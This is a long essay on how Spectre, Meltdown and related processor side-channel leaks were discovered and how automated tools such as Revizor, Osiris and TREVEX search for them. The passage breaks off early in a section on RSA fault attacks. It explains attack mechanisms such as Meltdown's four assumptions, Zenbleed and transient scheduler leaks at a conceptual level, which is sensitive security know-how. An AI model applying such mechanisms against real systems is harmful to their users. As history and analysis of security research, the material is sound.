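The oldest paper that people cite as a warning is *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, by Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995). They looked for features of Intel's processors that could undermine a secure system, and also discussed errors that others had reported in some versions. They argued that people examined hardware protection much less closely than software, and that this was harder to justify as hardware became more complex. That was good advice, but they could not have been describing either attack on Intel's chips, because they presented the paper in May 1995 and Intel did not sell a processor that ran instructions out of order until that November.

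Attacks through the cache followed about ten years later. In *Cache missing For Fun And Profit*, Percival studied Pentium 4 processors that ran two programs at once on the same core. He showed that the programs' shared cache gave them a fast covert channel, a hidden route for sending data from one to the other. A malicious program could also use the cache to attack the other program. In 2014 Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published Flush+Reload, a cache attack that relies on shared memory. Spectre uses Flush+Reload to recover the secret.

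From 2013, researchers found that processors also leak the layout of the kernel. Operating systems load the kernel at a random address so that an attacker doesn't know where to find anything in it, a defence called KASLR. Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz noticed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before it blocks the read. By timing these failed reads, a program could find out where the kernel was, though not what it contained. *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* (Fogh and Gruss, 2016) describes how to get similar information from prefetch instructions, which prompt the processor to load data into the cache before it is needed.

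The branch predictor also leaked information. In 2016 Dmitry Evtyushkin, Dmitry Ponomarev and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh showed that jumps in one program could collide in the predictor with jumps in another, and that these collisions revealed where code lay in memory. That December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser reported that recent Intel processors offered no effective way to clear the predictor's state.

Evtyushkin's group therefore already had an important part of Spectre in 2016. They knew that one program could affect the processor's predictions for another, but they used this to find addresses, not to make the other program read a secret. Evtyushkin said in 2018 that he had found just one way to use a long-standing design flaw, and that other ways of manipulating speculation turned out to be more serious.

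### Horn, Kocher and the other discoverers

Jann Horn, then 22, worked at Project Zero, the Google team that had published the first Rowhammer attacks. *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) reports that he started reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to make sure the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written, not to look for processor flaws. He read there that when a processor guesses wrong, the data it has fetched stays in the chip. He realised that his own code pattern might leak secrets, and then that the problem might extend well beyond his code.

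Horn's colleague Felix Wilhelm pointed him to research that Wilhelm and others had done on branch predictors. They had used the predictor to learn about another program. In what he called "a big aha moment", Horn realized he could instead use it to make the other program do speculative work it would not normally do. He tested some of his ideas on a computer borrowed from another colleague and reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, about five weeks after he opened the manuals. Horn (2018) listed three variants, Meltdown and two forms of Spectre, and had working exploits for a few Intel and AMD models.

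Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology told Davies that Horn had been "working from scratch", whereas the later teams had clues. This is a little too generous, because Horn already knew about the Graz group's work on timing and Wilhelm gave him a pointer at an important moment. He still needed very few experiments compared with the number of inferences he made.

Paul Kocher, who had published the first timing attack on cryptography in 1996, found Spectre independently. Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) began their conference talk on *Spectre Attacks* by explaining that physics no longer provided easy speed gains, as clock rates had almost stopped rising. Designers who can't raise the clock rate have to get more work done in each cycle, and speculation is one of the main ways to do this. This leads naturally to the question of what happens to a program's security checks when the processor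 runs ahead of them. A talk may not follow the order in which the ideas came, but this argument requires no secret fact about a particular chip. Kocher and colleagues noted in their first preprint that they had learned of Project Zero's overlapping work only after reporting their own results.

Horn, Gruss's group at Graz, and Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology each found Meltdown independently. The Graz group had already published a defence without knowing that the attack was possible. In May 2017, Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64* proposed a Linux change called KAISER, which removed the kernel's memory from a program's page tables while the program ran. He offered it as a remedy for the layout leaks that had led many researchers to consider KASLR "basically dead", but it also stopped Meltdown.

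KAISER makes it harder to say whether Meltdown was a new class of attack. The rule is that an attack is new if it gets past every fix for known causes, and a defender who had installed KAISER to stop layout leaks would already have been safe from Meltdown. But KAISER was only one possible fix for those leaks. A defender who had instead made every refused memory access take the same time would still have been exposed, because the processor would still have passed on the forbidden value. It therefore seems right to count Meltdown as a class of its own.

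### Fogh's route through covert channels

The most detailed first-hand account is Anders Fogh's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). Fogh worked for a German security consultancy, G DATA Advanced Analytics, and studied processors mostly in his spare time. He recalled that his 2016 work with Gruss left him with a vague feeling that they had seen only a small part of what was there. He wanted a break from caches, came across some covert channels by accident, and began to analyse the processor's pipeline, the series of stages through which instructions pass, to look for more. Frustrated by how slowly this went, he wrote a program, Covert Shotgun, to find the channels automatically.

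Covert Shotgun did not find Spectre or Meltdown. After talking with the Graz researchers at two conferences that autumn, Fogh began to believe a program might be able to read kernel memory, but he had no idea how. He made the connection to speculative execution around the turn of the year, while preparing slides about Covert Shotgun. At first he only wanted to improve the 2013 attack on the kernel's layout, so he named the project "undead KASLR".

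He did not expect it to work. In February 2017 he described the idea to Thomas Dullien (also known as Halvar Flake), who had co-developed the 2015 Rowhammer attack. Dullien's encouragement was a major reason he continued. In March, at the Troopers conference, he got a Spectre-style demonstration running on his laptop while sitting in the audience of another talk.

Later that month Fogh visited Gruss, Michael Schwarz and Clémentine Maurice in Graz to work on something else. He tried to interest them in the idea because he had too little time to pursue it alone, but they were busy too. Fogh wrote that he, Gruss and Schwarz were all "super skeptical" then, despite his small success at Troopers. Few people were better placed to judge the idea, and two of the three had published a leak that depended on the processor doing too much work for an unprivileged program. Horn had not yet begun reading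 the manuals when they decided to finish their existing projects first.

Fogh returned to the project in July, when his climbing partner's injury gave him some free evenings. He wasted a lot of time on experiments that were too complicated, then simplified them as much as he could. He published the results on 28 July, just before leaving for a holiday.

### The negative result of July 2017

Fogh (2017) wrote in *Negative Result* that most researchers would immediately think an ordinary program cannot read kernel memory "because 'page tables'". He found this unsatisfactory because the processor can use the program's own form of an address to look up data in its nearest cache before translating that address through the page tables, which is when it checks permission. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, since according to Intel's manuals the processor copies the permission settings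 into the cache along with the data. But he also knew that the processor raises the exception for a forbidden read only when the instruction retires, and he asked what it did with the value until then.

He planned to have the program read a kernel address and then use the value to choose which of its own addresses to read next. The processor would discard both reads, but the program could then find out which of its own data had entered the cache. The plan depended on four assumptions.

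1. The processor continues with later instructions after it has marked a read as forbidden.
2. Those instructions can run before the forbidden read retires.
3. A read among them can load data into the cache.
4. The forbidden read gives them the real value.

To gain time, Fogh put 300 additions, each using the result of the one before, ahead of the forbidden read. The processor had to do them one at a time, and because instructions retire in order, the forbidden read could not retire until the additions had finished. Meanwhile, other circuits in the processor could carry out the two reads. Two reads from main memory would have taken about 400 cycles, so he also arranged for the kernel value to be in the cache already.

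He ran the tests on an Intel i3-5005U, a Broadwell processor. He saw no way to test the first three assumptions separately, so he tested them together. The program read a kernel address that held zero, added this value to an address of its own, and read from the resulting address. After handling the exception, it timed another read of its own address. Fogh did this 1,000 times and left out the ten slowest runs. The timed read took about 71 cycles on average, compared with about 286 when he removed the second read from the program, so the second read had clearly brought the data into the cache even though its result was discarded.

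To test the fourth assumption, Fogh used a kernel address that held 4,096. If the real value reached the second read, that read would land 4,096 bytes further on, and the original address would stay out of the cache and be slow to read. Instead, the original address was fast to read, and the address 4,096 bytes further on was not in the cache. The processor had behaved as if the kernel value were zero. He then inserted an instruction that added 4,096 after the forbidden read, and the trace in the cache moved by the same amount. The later instructions were definitely running, but apparently without the secret. Fogh concluded that Intel's processor carried out the forbidden read but did not pass on the result.

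He was wrong, since Meltdown works on processors of that generation. Fogh later blamed the failure on having simplified the test too much. He did not say which simplification was responsible, but a plausible explanation is that a forbidden read on a vulnerable processor sometimes yields zero instead of the real value. The published attack treats zero as a failed attempt and tries again. If only a few of Fogh's runs yielded the real value, they would have made little difference to the average. Those runs would also have been the slow ones, so leaving out the ten slowest could have removed the evidence. This is a guess about his machine, but a reasonable test can easily miss a real effect in this way.

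In a section of the post called "Pandoras box", Fogh wrote that his other results showed that a program could observe the effects of work the processor had discarded, and that speculation continued even after a program had violated the boundary between itself and the kernel. He expected attackers to be able to steer speculation by influencing the branch predictor, and cited Evtyushkin's paper. This is close to a description of Spectre, and he later explained that he was alluding to his own unfinished experiments with it. Horn had reported the flaws to Intel eight weeks earlier, but the report was still secret, and neither Horn nor Fogh knew of the other's work.

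### Why several groups found the flaws at once

Fogh attributed the coincidence to years of shared groundwork. He compared processor research to mapping an unknown country, where everyone starts from the same map and so tends to reach the same places. By the end of 2016, he wrote, researchers knew that processors did more work than necessary on forbidden reads and that branches mattered, and some were investigating the pipeline. In his account, Meltdown was a single blind spot surrounded by known territory, and he thought most researchers did not believe there was a flaw there.

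Another case suggests that much of the difficulty lay in believing the attack could work. In *Vusec commentary on Meltdown and Spectre*, Giuffrida (2018) wrote that a member of his group at VU Amsterdam had reproduced "the bug" from "only public information and speculation" before the official announcement. By then the public information included Fogh's post and the work on KAISER. That researcher had a great advantage over anyone working in early 2017, because there were now signs that companies were preparing for something serious. A person who knows that an answer exists will keep trying after an experiment fails, whereas Fogh had to decide how many free evenings to spend on an idea that he and his friends doubted.

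The groundwork drew attention to speculative execution and supplied measurements that nobody could have obtained from a manual, such as how the predictor stores addresses. Those measurements were essential only for some of the attacks.

### Could a reader have deduced Spectre?

The facts behind the bounds check bypass were public years before 2017. Processors had long used speculative execution, and *How the spectre and meltdown hacks really worked (2019)*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, credits it with much of the improvement in computing power over about 25 years. Programmers knew that processors predict whether a check will pass. Percival and others had shown in 2005 that one program can learn from the cache what another has read. If Horn's recollection is right, Intel's manuals disclosed the remaining fact, that data fetched on a wrong guess stays in the chip.

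A perfect reader could have put these facts together and even estimated whether there was enough time for the attack. If the secret byte is in the cache and the length of the list is not, the processor has nearly 200 cycles to run the few instructions needed to request the second piece of data. The number of instructions a processor can hold at once was also in print. A Haswell processor can hold 192 small operations, and Kocher and colleagues found that their attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions inserted between the check and the leaking read.

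Measurement was needed to confirm the attack and make it reliable. For example, the program in the first preprint multiplied the secret byte by 256, while the later version multiplied it by 4,096. Processors often fetch nearby data in advance, which can leave false traces in the cache. The larger spacing avoids this by putting each possible value of the byte on a different page of memory. Someone working only on paper might well have chosen too small a number, but an afternoon of testing would have corrected it.

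No one seems to have noticed an anomaly first, so the gap between anomaly and recognition is hard to measure. Horn and Kocher both started from how processors work and inferred that there should be a leak. They did so about twelve years after enough facts were public to make that inference possible.

A writer on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, disagrees with this account. He says that many people had theorised that processors could leak secrets, and that he helped with a project on this from 2008, but that nobody outside Intel then knew exactly how its caches and speculation worked. He thinks the attacks became practical only once researchers had worked out the internal designs.

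This is a good objection for branch target injection. To make the predictor wrong about another program's jump, the attacker has to know which address bits the predictor uses to tell jumps apart. Evtyushkin's group had concluded from experiments on Haswell that the lowest 30 or so bits mattered. Kocher and colleagues found that matching 20 was enough. On one Haswell processor the prediction also depended on about 29 earlier jumps, which the attacker had to imitate. A perfect reader could have suspected this attack from knowing that the predictor was shared, but could hardly have built it without measurements.

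The objection is much weaker for the bounds check bypass, for which the attacker only has to repeat valid requests until the processor expects another. The attacker also doesn't need the exact details of the cache, since a fast read is easy to tell from a slow one. When the researchers attacked the Linux kernel through a feature that runs small programs supplied by users, the attack worked on an Intel processor in the default setting, but on an AMD processor only in another setting, and they did not know why. A reader could have predicted that such attacks would work on many machines, but lacked the detail to predict that difference.

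The limiting factor in finding the bounds check bypass was therefore insight, including the willingness to take the idea seriously. Finding branch target injection depended on both insight and published measurements of predictors, and Horn needed a pointer to those measurements before he saw how to apply them in reverse.

### Could a reader have deduced Meltdown?

The public facts about Meltdown were substantial but not conclusive. After 2013, it was known that a processor does a great deal of work on a forbidden read before refusing it. According to the manuals, exceptions come at retirement. A perfect reader could have combined these facts into the four assumptions Fogh listed, with good reason to believe the first three.

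The fourth could not be deduced from the published rules, because a chip that passes on the forbidden value and one that substitutes zero behave identically under those rules, and both kinds were on sale. The manuals gave some reason to expect the safer design, since the processor keeps the permission settings next to the data in its nearest cache and so could check them at once. A reader who reasoned without error would have been right about either most Intel processors or AMD's, but not both, depending on which design seemed more natural.

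Researchers had to measure whether, on each kind of chip, the instructions after a forbidden read ever receive the real value. The measurement needs only a program and a clock, but Fogh's experience shows that it was easy to get wrong. A better reasoner might have noticed that a result of zero was ambiguous, since the processor might always withhold the value or might have done so only in most runs. That ambiguity was a reason to look at the individual runs and repeat the test under other conditions. The hypothesis was already correct, so insight mattered here in designing the experiment.

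If the 2013 observation counts as the anomaly, researchers took about four years to recognise its significance. During that time they treated it as a smaller security problem, one that concerned where the kernel was in memory and not what it contained. Each new paper improved the attack for finding the kernel's location, and the defences that followed were meant to hide that location.

It is therefore mostly right that Spectre could be deduced from documents while Meltdown depended on an undocumented design choice, if "Spectre" means the bounds check bypass and "documents" means public ones. An Intel engineer could have read the design files to find out whether Meltdown would work. A much better reasoner with only public documents could plausibly have described the bounds check bypass by about 2005 and listed Meltdown as a possibility. If it also had ordinary access to a machine, it could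 have confirmed both on computers of the time, since the flaws had been in Intel's processors for more than a decade when Horn reported them.

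## Programs that search processors for leaks

After Spectre and Meltdown were announced in January 2018, researchers knew what sort of leak to look for, and several groups wrote programs to search for more. Such a program needs a rule for telling a leak from normal behaviour. The groups chose quite different rules, and each program's rule largely determined what it could find.

### Revizor: comparing runs that should look alike

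In *Revizor*, Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) began by writing down what a processor is allowed to reveal, in a statement they call a contract. One part lists what an attacker may learn from each instruction, such as the address of every read and write. The other part lists the wrong guesses whose effects an attacker may see, such as taking the wrong side of a branch. Under the strictest contract they tested, an attacker may learn which instructions a program ran and which addresses it used, but nothing from work that the processor later discarded.

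Revizor then generates a short random program and, initially, 50 random inputs. An emulator, software that imitates the processor's published instruction set, runs the program with each input and records everything the contract allows an attacker to learn. Revizor groups the inputs that produce identical records. An attacker who learns only what the contract allows cannot tell the inputs in a group apart.

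Next, the real processor runs the same program with the same inputs. Revizor fills the nearest cache with its own data before each run and checks afterwards which parts the program has displaced. If two inputs from the same group leave different traces in the cache, the processor has revealed something that the contract forbids. The requirement covers every program *P*, every pair of inputs *x* and *y*, and every internal state *C* of the processor:

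If Contract(*P*, *x*) = Contract(*P*, *y*), then Trace(*P*, *x*, *C*) = Trace(*P*, *y*, *C*).

Suppose a program reads a second list at position *y*, but only if *y* is less than 10. The read should never happen when *y* is 20 or 30, so these two inputs produce the same record under a contract that leaves out discarded work. If the processor guesses that the check will pass, it reads position 20 in one run and position 30 in the other, and the two runs leave different traces in the cache. This is the core of Spectre's bounds check bypass. Revizor can detect it without a description of the branch predictor, because it compares cache traces only with other cache traces.

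Getting the same trace twice from a real processor is the hard part, because earlier runs train the predictors, so two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to their inputs. Revizor uses this effect by running many inputs in a row, so that each run prepares the processor for the next in a varied but repeatable way. When two traces differ, Revizor swaps the two inputs' places in the sequence and runs them again. If the difference goes away when both inputs run in the same place, Revizor discards it.

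It also repeats each measurement 50 times and ignores any trace that appears only once. This could discard evidence of a real leak, as may have happened in Fogh's failed Meltdown test, when he left out his slowest runs. Oleksenko and colleagues accepted the risk because somebody has to investigate every reported violation by hand, and the rare ones were very hard to reproduce.

### Spectre in five minutes

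On an ordinary desktop PC, Revizor took just under five minutes on average to find the bounds check bypass. It took 73 minutes to find another form of Spectre, in which the processor reads from memory before an earlier write to the same place has finished. It found microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a family of attacks published in 2019, in under six minutes. In these attacks, a read that needs special handling briefly receives leftover data from the processor's internal buffers. On a newer chip that Intel had protected against MDS, Revizor found a known weakness in the protection in under eight minutes.

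These times suggest that Spectre was not well hidden. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that the same leak shows up in many programs, and the search has to find only one of them. Most of what Revizor needed was old. Computer scientists had defined secrecy by comparing pairs of runs since the early 1980s, and cache attacks dated from 2005. A group that had built such a tool in, say, 2008 could probably have found Spectre without first guessing that it existed. But the group would have needed a reason to check whether the traces in a cache matched what the program was supposed to do, and few people saw one before 2018.

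The comparison also overstates the tool's ability, because its developers knew where to look. In one test, Revizor searched an Intel Skylake processor for 24 hours and found nothing. A patch against the slower form of Spectre was switched on, and the generated programs contained no branches. The developers then added a mode that makes some memory accesses use microcode, the small internal programs with which a processor handles complicated cases, and Revizor found MDS on the same chip within minutes. They presumably added the mode because they knew that MDS depends on such accesses. Without that knowledge, they might have taken the first result as evidence that the chip did not leak.

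Everything new that Revizor found in 2021 was a variant of a known attack. In one variant, the time a division takes depends on the numbers being divided, and that time determines whether a later read starts before the processor detects its wrong prediction. The cache therefore reveals something about the numbers. Existing defences prevented this, so the team did not report it to Intel. An anonymous reviewer who reran the experiments found another variant that the developers had never seen, which shows how much a random search depends on luck.

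### Osiris and Transynther

Revizor looks for new leaks into a cache that everyone already knows how to observe, while Osiris looks for new ways to observe a processor. In *Osiris*, Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) noticed that most known timing channels have three steps. The first puts part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and the third times an instruction to show whether it changed. In the standard cache attack, the steps are clearing a piece of data from the cache, reading it, and timing another read.

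Osiris tries every combination of single instructions for the three steps. It times the third instruction with and without the second, and a clear difference suggests a channel. It then checks, in further runs, that the first instruction restores the original state and that the difference remains when it tests the combinations in a different order. Weber and colleagues started with a list of 14,039 forms of Intel-style instructions, of which an ordinary program can run about 3,400 on a given chip. On the oldest processor they tested, Osiris took nearly five days to try all 38.5 billion combinations.

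Weber and colleagues ran Osiris for over 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors. On one laptop chip it reported 68,597 combinations, which it sorted into 16 groups by the instructions involved. Across all the chips it rediscovered two known channels and found four new ones. One of the new channels uses the instruction that produces random numbers. A program can detect that another core has recently run this instruction, and they sent 95 bits a second this way between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud.

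Whether these are new classes depends on how one describes the cause. If the known cause is "programs share a cache", the random-number channel is new, because a defender who had isolated every cache would still have been exposed to it. If the cause is "programs share a part whose state affects timing", the channel is another example of something researchers have known about for decades. The broader description seems to me more useful for anyone defending a processor, because it gives them reason to check every shared part, and by that description Osiris found variants of a known class.

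The search also reflected its developers' expectations. Their method could not find seven of the twelve known timing channels they compared it with, mostly because those channels need several instructions in a step or carefully chosen addresses. The team also left out jumps, partly because a stray jump can crash the test and partly because other researchers had studied branches so thoroughly that the team did not expect to find anything new there.

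Transynther, a tool that Daniel Moghimi and colleagues published in 2020, was based even more closely on known attacks. It recombined and altered the building blocks of existing MDS attacks and tested the results on real processors. It found variants of MDS, as it was designed to.

### Zenbleed and a rule with no secrets in it

Tavis Ormandy of Google took a different approach in 2023 and found a flaw in every AMD Zen 2 processor. He recounts in *Zenbleed* that processor makers already test their chips with large numbers of random programs. He thought he had done two things differently, perhaps because he had no background in electrical engineering.

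One was to guide the search. Fuzzers for ordinary software work best when they can track which parts of the code each input reaches, but a finished chip does not provide this information. It does have performance counters, which record events such as cache misses to help engineers speed up their programs. Ormandy fed these counts to his fuzzer so that it would favour programs that caused unusual events. This led the fuzzer to trigger a little-known optimisation in how AMD chips merge register contents, without any hint from him.

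The other was his way of recognising a wrong result. For each random program, he generated a second version with the same instructions in the same order, but with barriers between them that stop the processor from working ahead. The two versions may run at very different speeds, but they have to end with the same values in the registers, so any difference meant that something had gone wrong inside the chip.

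The flaw lies in how the processor clears part of a register. It sets a flag meaning "this is zero" instead of storing zeros, and releases the storage for other uses. If the processor cleared the register because of a wrong guess, it has to undo the step. Under precise timing, Zen 2 chips undo it by just removing the flag, even though the storage may by then hold data from another program. Ormandy could read about 30 kb a second from each core, fast enough to catch passwords as people logged in.

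Ormandy's rule doesn't mention secrets, caches or attackers. It follows from the published instruction set, which requires the same answer whether or not the processor works ahead. AMD's optimisation guide described the merging feature, but a reader could not have learned from any public document that the chip undid the clearing step incorrectly. Ormandy had to run tests on a real chip to find the flaw, and he doesn't say how long the search took. Because the mistake is limited to one generation of one company's processors, Zenbleed counts as an instance rather than a new class, even though its cause was unlike any that researchers had reported before.

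### AMD's scheduler leaks and TREVEX

Revizor originally tested one program at a time. It could detect when a processor revealed too much about a program, but not whether the information crossed from one protected area into another. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended Revizor so that a single test could involve several parties, such as a program and the kernel, or two virtual machines.

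According to *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak!* (2025), Flavien Solt's own summary of the work, the new version found four new leaks in 88 machine-days and raised only two false alarms. It also rediscovered every known leak that it should have been able to find, including Meltdown, which the 2021 version had been unable to find because it could not handle the exceptions.

Two of the new leaks are transient scheduler attacks, which affect AMD's Family 19h processors. A processor often starts an instruction before the read it depends on has delivered its value, expecting the value to arrive in time. These chips speed up lookups in the nearest cache by comparing a short tag made from the address. In one attack, the tag matches but the right data isn't there. The read can then briefly appear to have finished, and later instructions receive whatever was stored under the matching tag. In the other,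 a read waiting for the value of a recent write picks up an older value left in the same slot. Both attacks can leak kernel data to an ordinary program. The remaining two leaks reveal the contents of certain system registers.

The project page for Microsoft's *Revizor* lists twelve finds since 2021. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) reported two of them. In one, instructions that compare strings of text run past the end of the string during work that the processor later discards. In the other, a 64-bit division on Intel chips briefly uses only part of one of its numbers. Few people would have thought to test these triggers, and a random search has the advantage of trying instructions whether or not they look interesting. But in both cases the processor acts on a wrong value and leaves a trace before correcting itself, which Meltdown and Spectre had already shown could happen.

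TREVEX, which Daniel Weber and Michael Schwarz of the Osiris team built with three colleagues, uses neither a contract nor an emulator. *TREVEX* (2026) describes it as a search for any unexpected flow of data through discarded work. SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), an independent analysis, explains how it detects a leak. Two programs run side by side on the same core and carry out the same or similar instructions, which fills the core's hidden buffers with recognisable values without anyone having to know which buffers matter. An instruction in the attacking program should have a single correct result, so if the cache shows traces of two different results, one of them came from somewhere it should not have.

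The team spent 25 hours on each of 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. Each run tried each of 14,000 instructions in 100 test cases, repeated 100 times, or 140 million executions in total. The main finding was that the floating-point divider in older AMD chips leaks values. The researchers showed that even a malicious website could use the leak to steal data from other parts of the system. AMD judged the practical risk to be limited because the leak exposes only certain data and few programs rely heavily on such operations. Revizor had already found in 2023 that AMD's integer divider could leak the results of earlier divisions. A careful reader of that result could well have asked whether the floating-point divider leaked too, but would have needed a test to find out.

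TREVEX also set off an argument over classification. In 2021 researchers in Amsterdam had described an attack in which a calculation on extremely small numbers briefly gives a wrong result before microcode corrects it. TREVEX found that on AMD chips, ordinary inputs could have the same effect if their product was too small to represent. TREVEX at first reported this as a new issue, but AMD replied that it fell within the 2021 description, which did not require unusual inputs. SecWest found the reply defensible but incomplete. The finding is a variant of a known class, because software that followed AMD's advice and rounded all extremely small numbers to zero was still safe, while a defence that only checked the inputs would miss the new form.

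### Leaks outside the search

People also kept finding leaks by hand in these years, including some in places the programs did not search. In 2025 a group at ETH Zurich published Branch Privilege Injection, an attack on Intel's defences against branch target injection. Since 2018 Intel's predictors have labelled each prediction with the privilege level of the code that produced it, so that an ordinary program cannot influence the kernel's predictions. The group showed that the predictor finishes recording a jump slightly after the processor makes it. If the processor enters the kernel before the recording is finished, the predictor gives the program's prediction the kernel's label.

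According to the university, Johannes Wikner was examining Intel's fixes for an earlier attack when he noticed an odd signal in the cache that appeared whether the fixes were on or off. His colleague Sandro Rüegge then worked out the cause. The 2021 version of Revizor could not have detected this, because it generated no jumps of the necessary kind. Still, reasoning did not replace experiment here, since the discovery began with an unexpected measurement. Some of this manual work may soon take less effort. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to design and run such measurements.

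A flaw from August 2026 is even further beyond what these programs can find. Safe RET is a Linux defence that keeps an attacker from influencing where an AMD processor predicts a function will return. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker can disrupt the Safe RET sequence by interrupting the processor at the right moment. AMD credited a researcher named Trujillo, who demonstrated the attack on the first two Zen generations, and said that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also affected. Interrupts disturb measurements of tiny timing differences, so the original Revizor switched them off and Osiris ran on an isolated core to avoid them. This made the results cleaner but prevented the programs from finding any leak that needs an interrupt.

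### CheckMate: variants deduced from a model

The tools described so far all ran on finished chips. CheckMate, from 2018, is the best evidence that a machine can deduce new attacks of this kind without a finished chip. Its user describes a processor as a set of rules about the order in which events must happen. For example, the processor must create a cache entry before a read can use it, and the entry stays usable until something removes it. The user also describes an attack pattern in the same terms. A solver then looks for short programs that could produce the pattern on a processor that obeys those rules. *MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime* (2018) calls the results security litmus tests, meaning exploits reduced to their most abstract form. A person can turn one into a working program.

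Given an older cache attack as the pattern, the solver produced two attacks that nobody had described. Both use the messages that processor cores exchange to keep their caches consistent. When one core prepares to write to memory, it signals the others to drop their copies of that data. In the model, a core could send this signal even for a write it later discarded, and so leave a trace in another core's cache. The researchers then wrote a program that carried out one of the attacks, SpectrePrime, on an Intel processor.

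Other researchers kept assuming that a discarded write does not change the cache, and at least two proposed defences depended on this. Revizor tested the assumption in 2021 and found a violation on Coffee Lake but none on the older Skylake. Oleksenko and colleagues noted that CheckMate had predicted the violation in 2018. CheckMate's deduction was correct, but it took a test to show which chips it applied to.

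CheckMate's success depended on what its users had put into the model. They included speculative execution and its discarded results a few weeks after Spectre had shown that these mattered. They also had to decide whether a core sends its messages before a write is final, which the published instruction set does not specify. The attack pattern was already about twelve years old. The solver worked out what followed from these facts, and it could not have produced either attack if its users had left speculation out of the model.

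A more recent tool searches a processor's design, which engineers write as source code and can simulate in full before the chip is manufactured. *Phantom Trails*, by de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues, argues that most tools for this stage narrow the search with templates of known flaws, and so risk finding only what the templates describe. Their tool instead uses a general way of detecting leaked data. On BOOM, a processor whose source code is public, it found all the known forms of Spectre and Meltdown within 24 hours, along with a new variant specific to that design, without a physical experiment. Intel and AMD could do the same with their own designs, but outsiders can do it only for the few processors with public source code.

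### AutoCAT: trial and error in a simulated cache

AutoCAT learned its attacks through reinforcement learning instead of deducing them. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours the ones that earn a reward. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) describes this as a game between an attacker and a simulated cache. At each turn the attacker can read a location and time it, clear a location from the cache, let the victim program run, or guess which address the victim used. The simulator reports whether each read was fast or slow, and a guess ends the round. The program started with no information about how to attack a cache. After enough rounds, it learned sequences of actions that reveal the address, including well-known attacks and a new, stealthier one that also worked on real processors.

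AutoCAT needed no example attacks, which is impressive, but its list of actions contains every component of the standard cache attacks, and its reward specifies which secret to go after. The simulated world consists of a cache and a victim, with no speculative execution, so AutoCAT could not have found Spectre there however long it trained.

### Classes, variants and the human part

These programs found variants of known classes and flaws specific to one company's chips, but no new class as broad as Spectre. That doesn't prove a program cannot find a new class. Revizor's basic rule is more general than Spectre, and it would have caught Spectre in 2008 as easily as in 2021. Researchers built the tools after the classes they were best suited to find were already known, and any undiscovered class may depend on conditions that none of the tools covers.

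People also stayed involved after the search started. In the 2021 tests on programs with branches, Revizor's first reported violation of the strictest contract was the bounds check bypass. After such a violation, somebody has to study the program, recognise the cause and write a looser contract that permits that leak, so that the search can find others. That person decides what counts as already known, and if they explain a violation wrongly, the next contract may permit a new leak along with the old one.

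The rules depend on earlier discoveries to different degrees. Transynther needed working MDS attacks to start from. TREVEX needed the general lesson that processors briefly pass on wrong values. Ormandy's rule needed only the published instruction set, so a tester could have written it before Spectre was known. But it catches only mistakes that change a program's final result, and Spectre never changes that result. To catch Spectre, someone first had to decide that a trace in the cache matters even when the result is correct, and that judgement came from people who had spent years attacking caches.

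Machine time was not the main obstacle to these searches. TREVEX needed about a day per chip, and twenty computers could do 88 machine-days of work in less than a week. A much better reasoner with ordinary machine access could therefore gain a lot by choosing better rules and by varying conditions that others hold fixed, such as interrupts. With only documents, it could still list attacks that follow from a plausible model of a processor, as CheckMate did, but it would not know which of them worked on a particular chip.

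## Attacks on cryptographic devices: faults, timing and power

Between December 1995 and June 1998, researchers announced three new ways to extract a secret key from a device that encrypts or signs messages. One uses the time the device takes, another the errors it makes, and the third the electric current it draws. All three attack the device that carries out the cipher rather than the cipher's mathematics. Although the attacks came from the same small field, their discoverers relied on experiment to very different degrees. Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton worked out the fault attack on paper and did not test it on a device. Paul Kocher worked out the timing attack from the way programs multiply large numbers, then checked it on a desktop computer. He found the third attack, power analysis, after buying an oscilloscope.

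### RSA signatures in two halves

Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, announced the fault attack in a press release on 25 September 1996. The discoverers published their first full paper in 1997. Their simplest attack is on RSA, a widely used method of signing messages.

An RSA key starts with two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* and an exponent *e* are public, while the signer keeps another exponent, *d*, secret. To sign a message *x*, the signer raises it to the power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and taking the remainder again, which should give back *x*. Anyone who can factor *N* into its two primes can work out *d*, but nobody knows how to factor *N* in a reasonable time when the primes are as large as those used in practice.

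If *p* = 11, *q* = 17, *N* = 187 and *e* = 3, then *d* can be 107. The signature on the message 2 is the remainder when 2¹⁰⁷ is divided by 187, which is 161. It is valid because dividing 161³ by 187 leaves a remainder of 2, the message.

Most devices use a shortcut based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 11 and 17 determine any number from 0 to 186. The device therefore computes the signature in two halves. Modulo 11, it can reduce the exponent 107 to 7, and 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 7. Modulo 17, it can reduce the exponent to 11, and 2¹¹ leaves 8. The device then combines the halves as 34 × 7 + 154 × 8 = 1,470, which leaves 161 after division by 187. The constants 34 and 154 depend only on the key, so the device can store them in advance. With real keys, each half uses an exponent and numbers half as long and takes about an eighth of the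 time, so the whole signature takes about a quarter as long.

### How one wrong signature reveals the key

Suppose something flips a bit while the device is working modulo 11, and it gets 6 instead of 7. The other half is still 8. The device combines them as 34 × 6 + 154 × 8 = 1,436 and outputs the remainder, 127.

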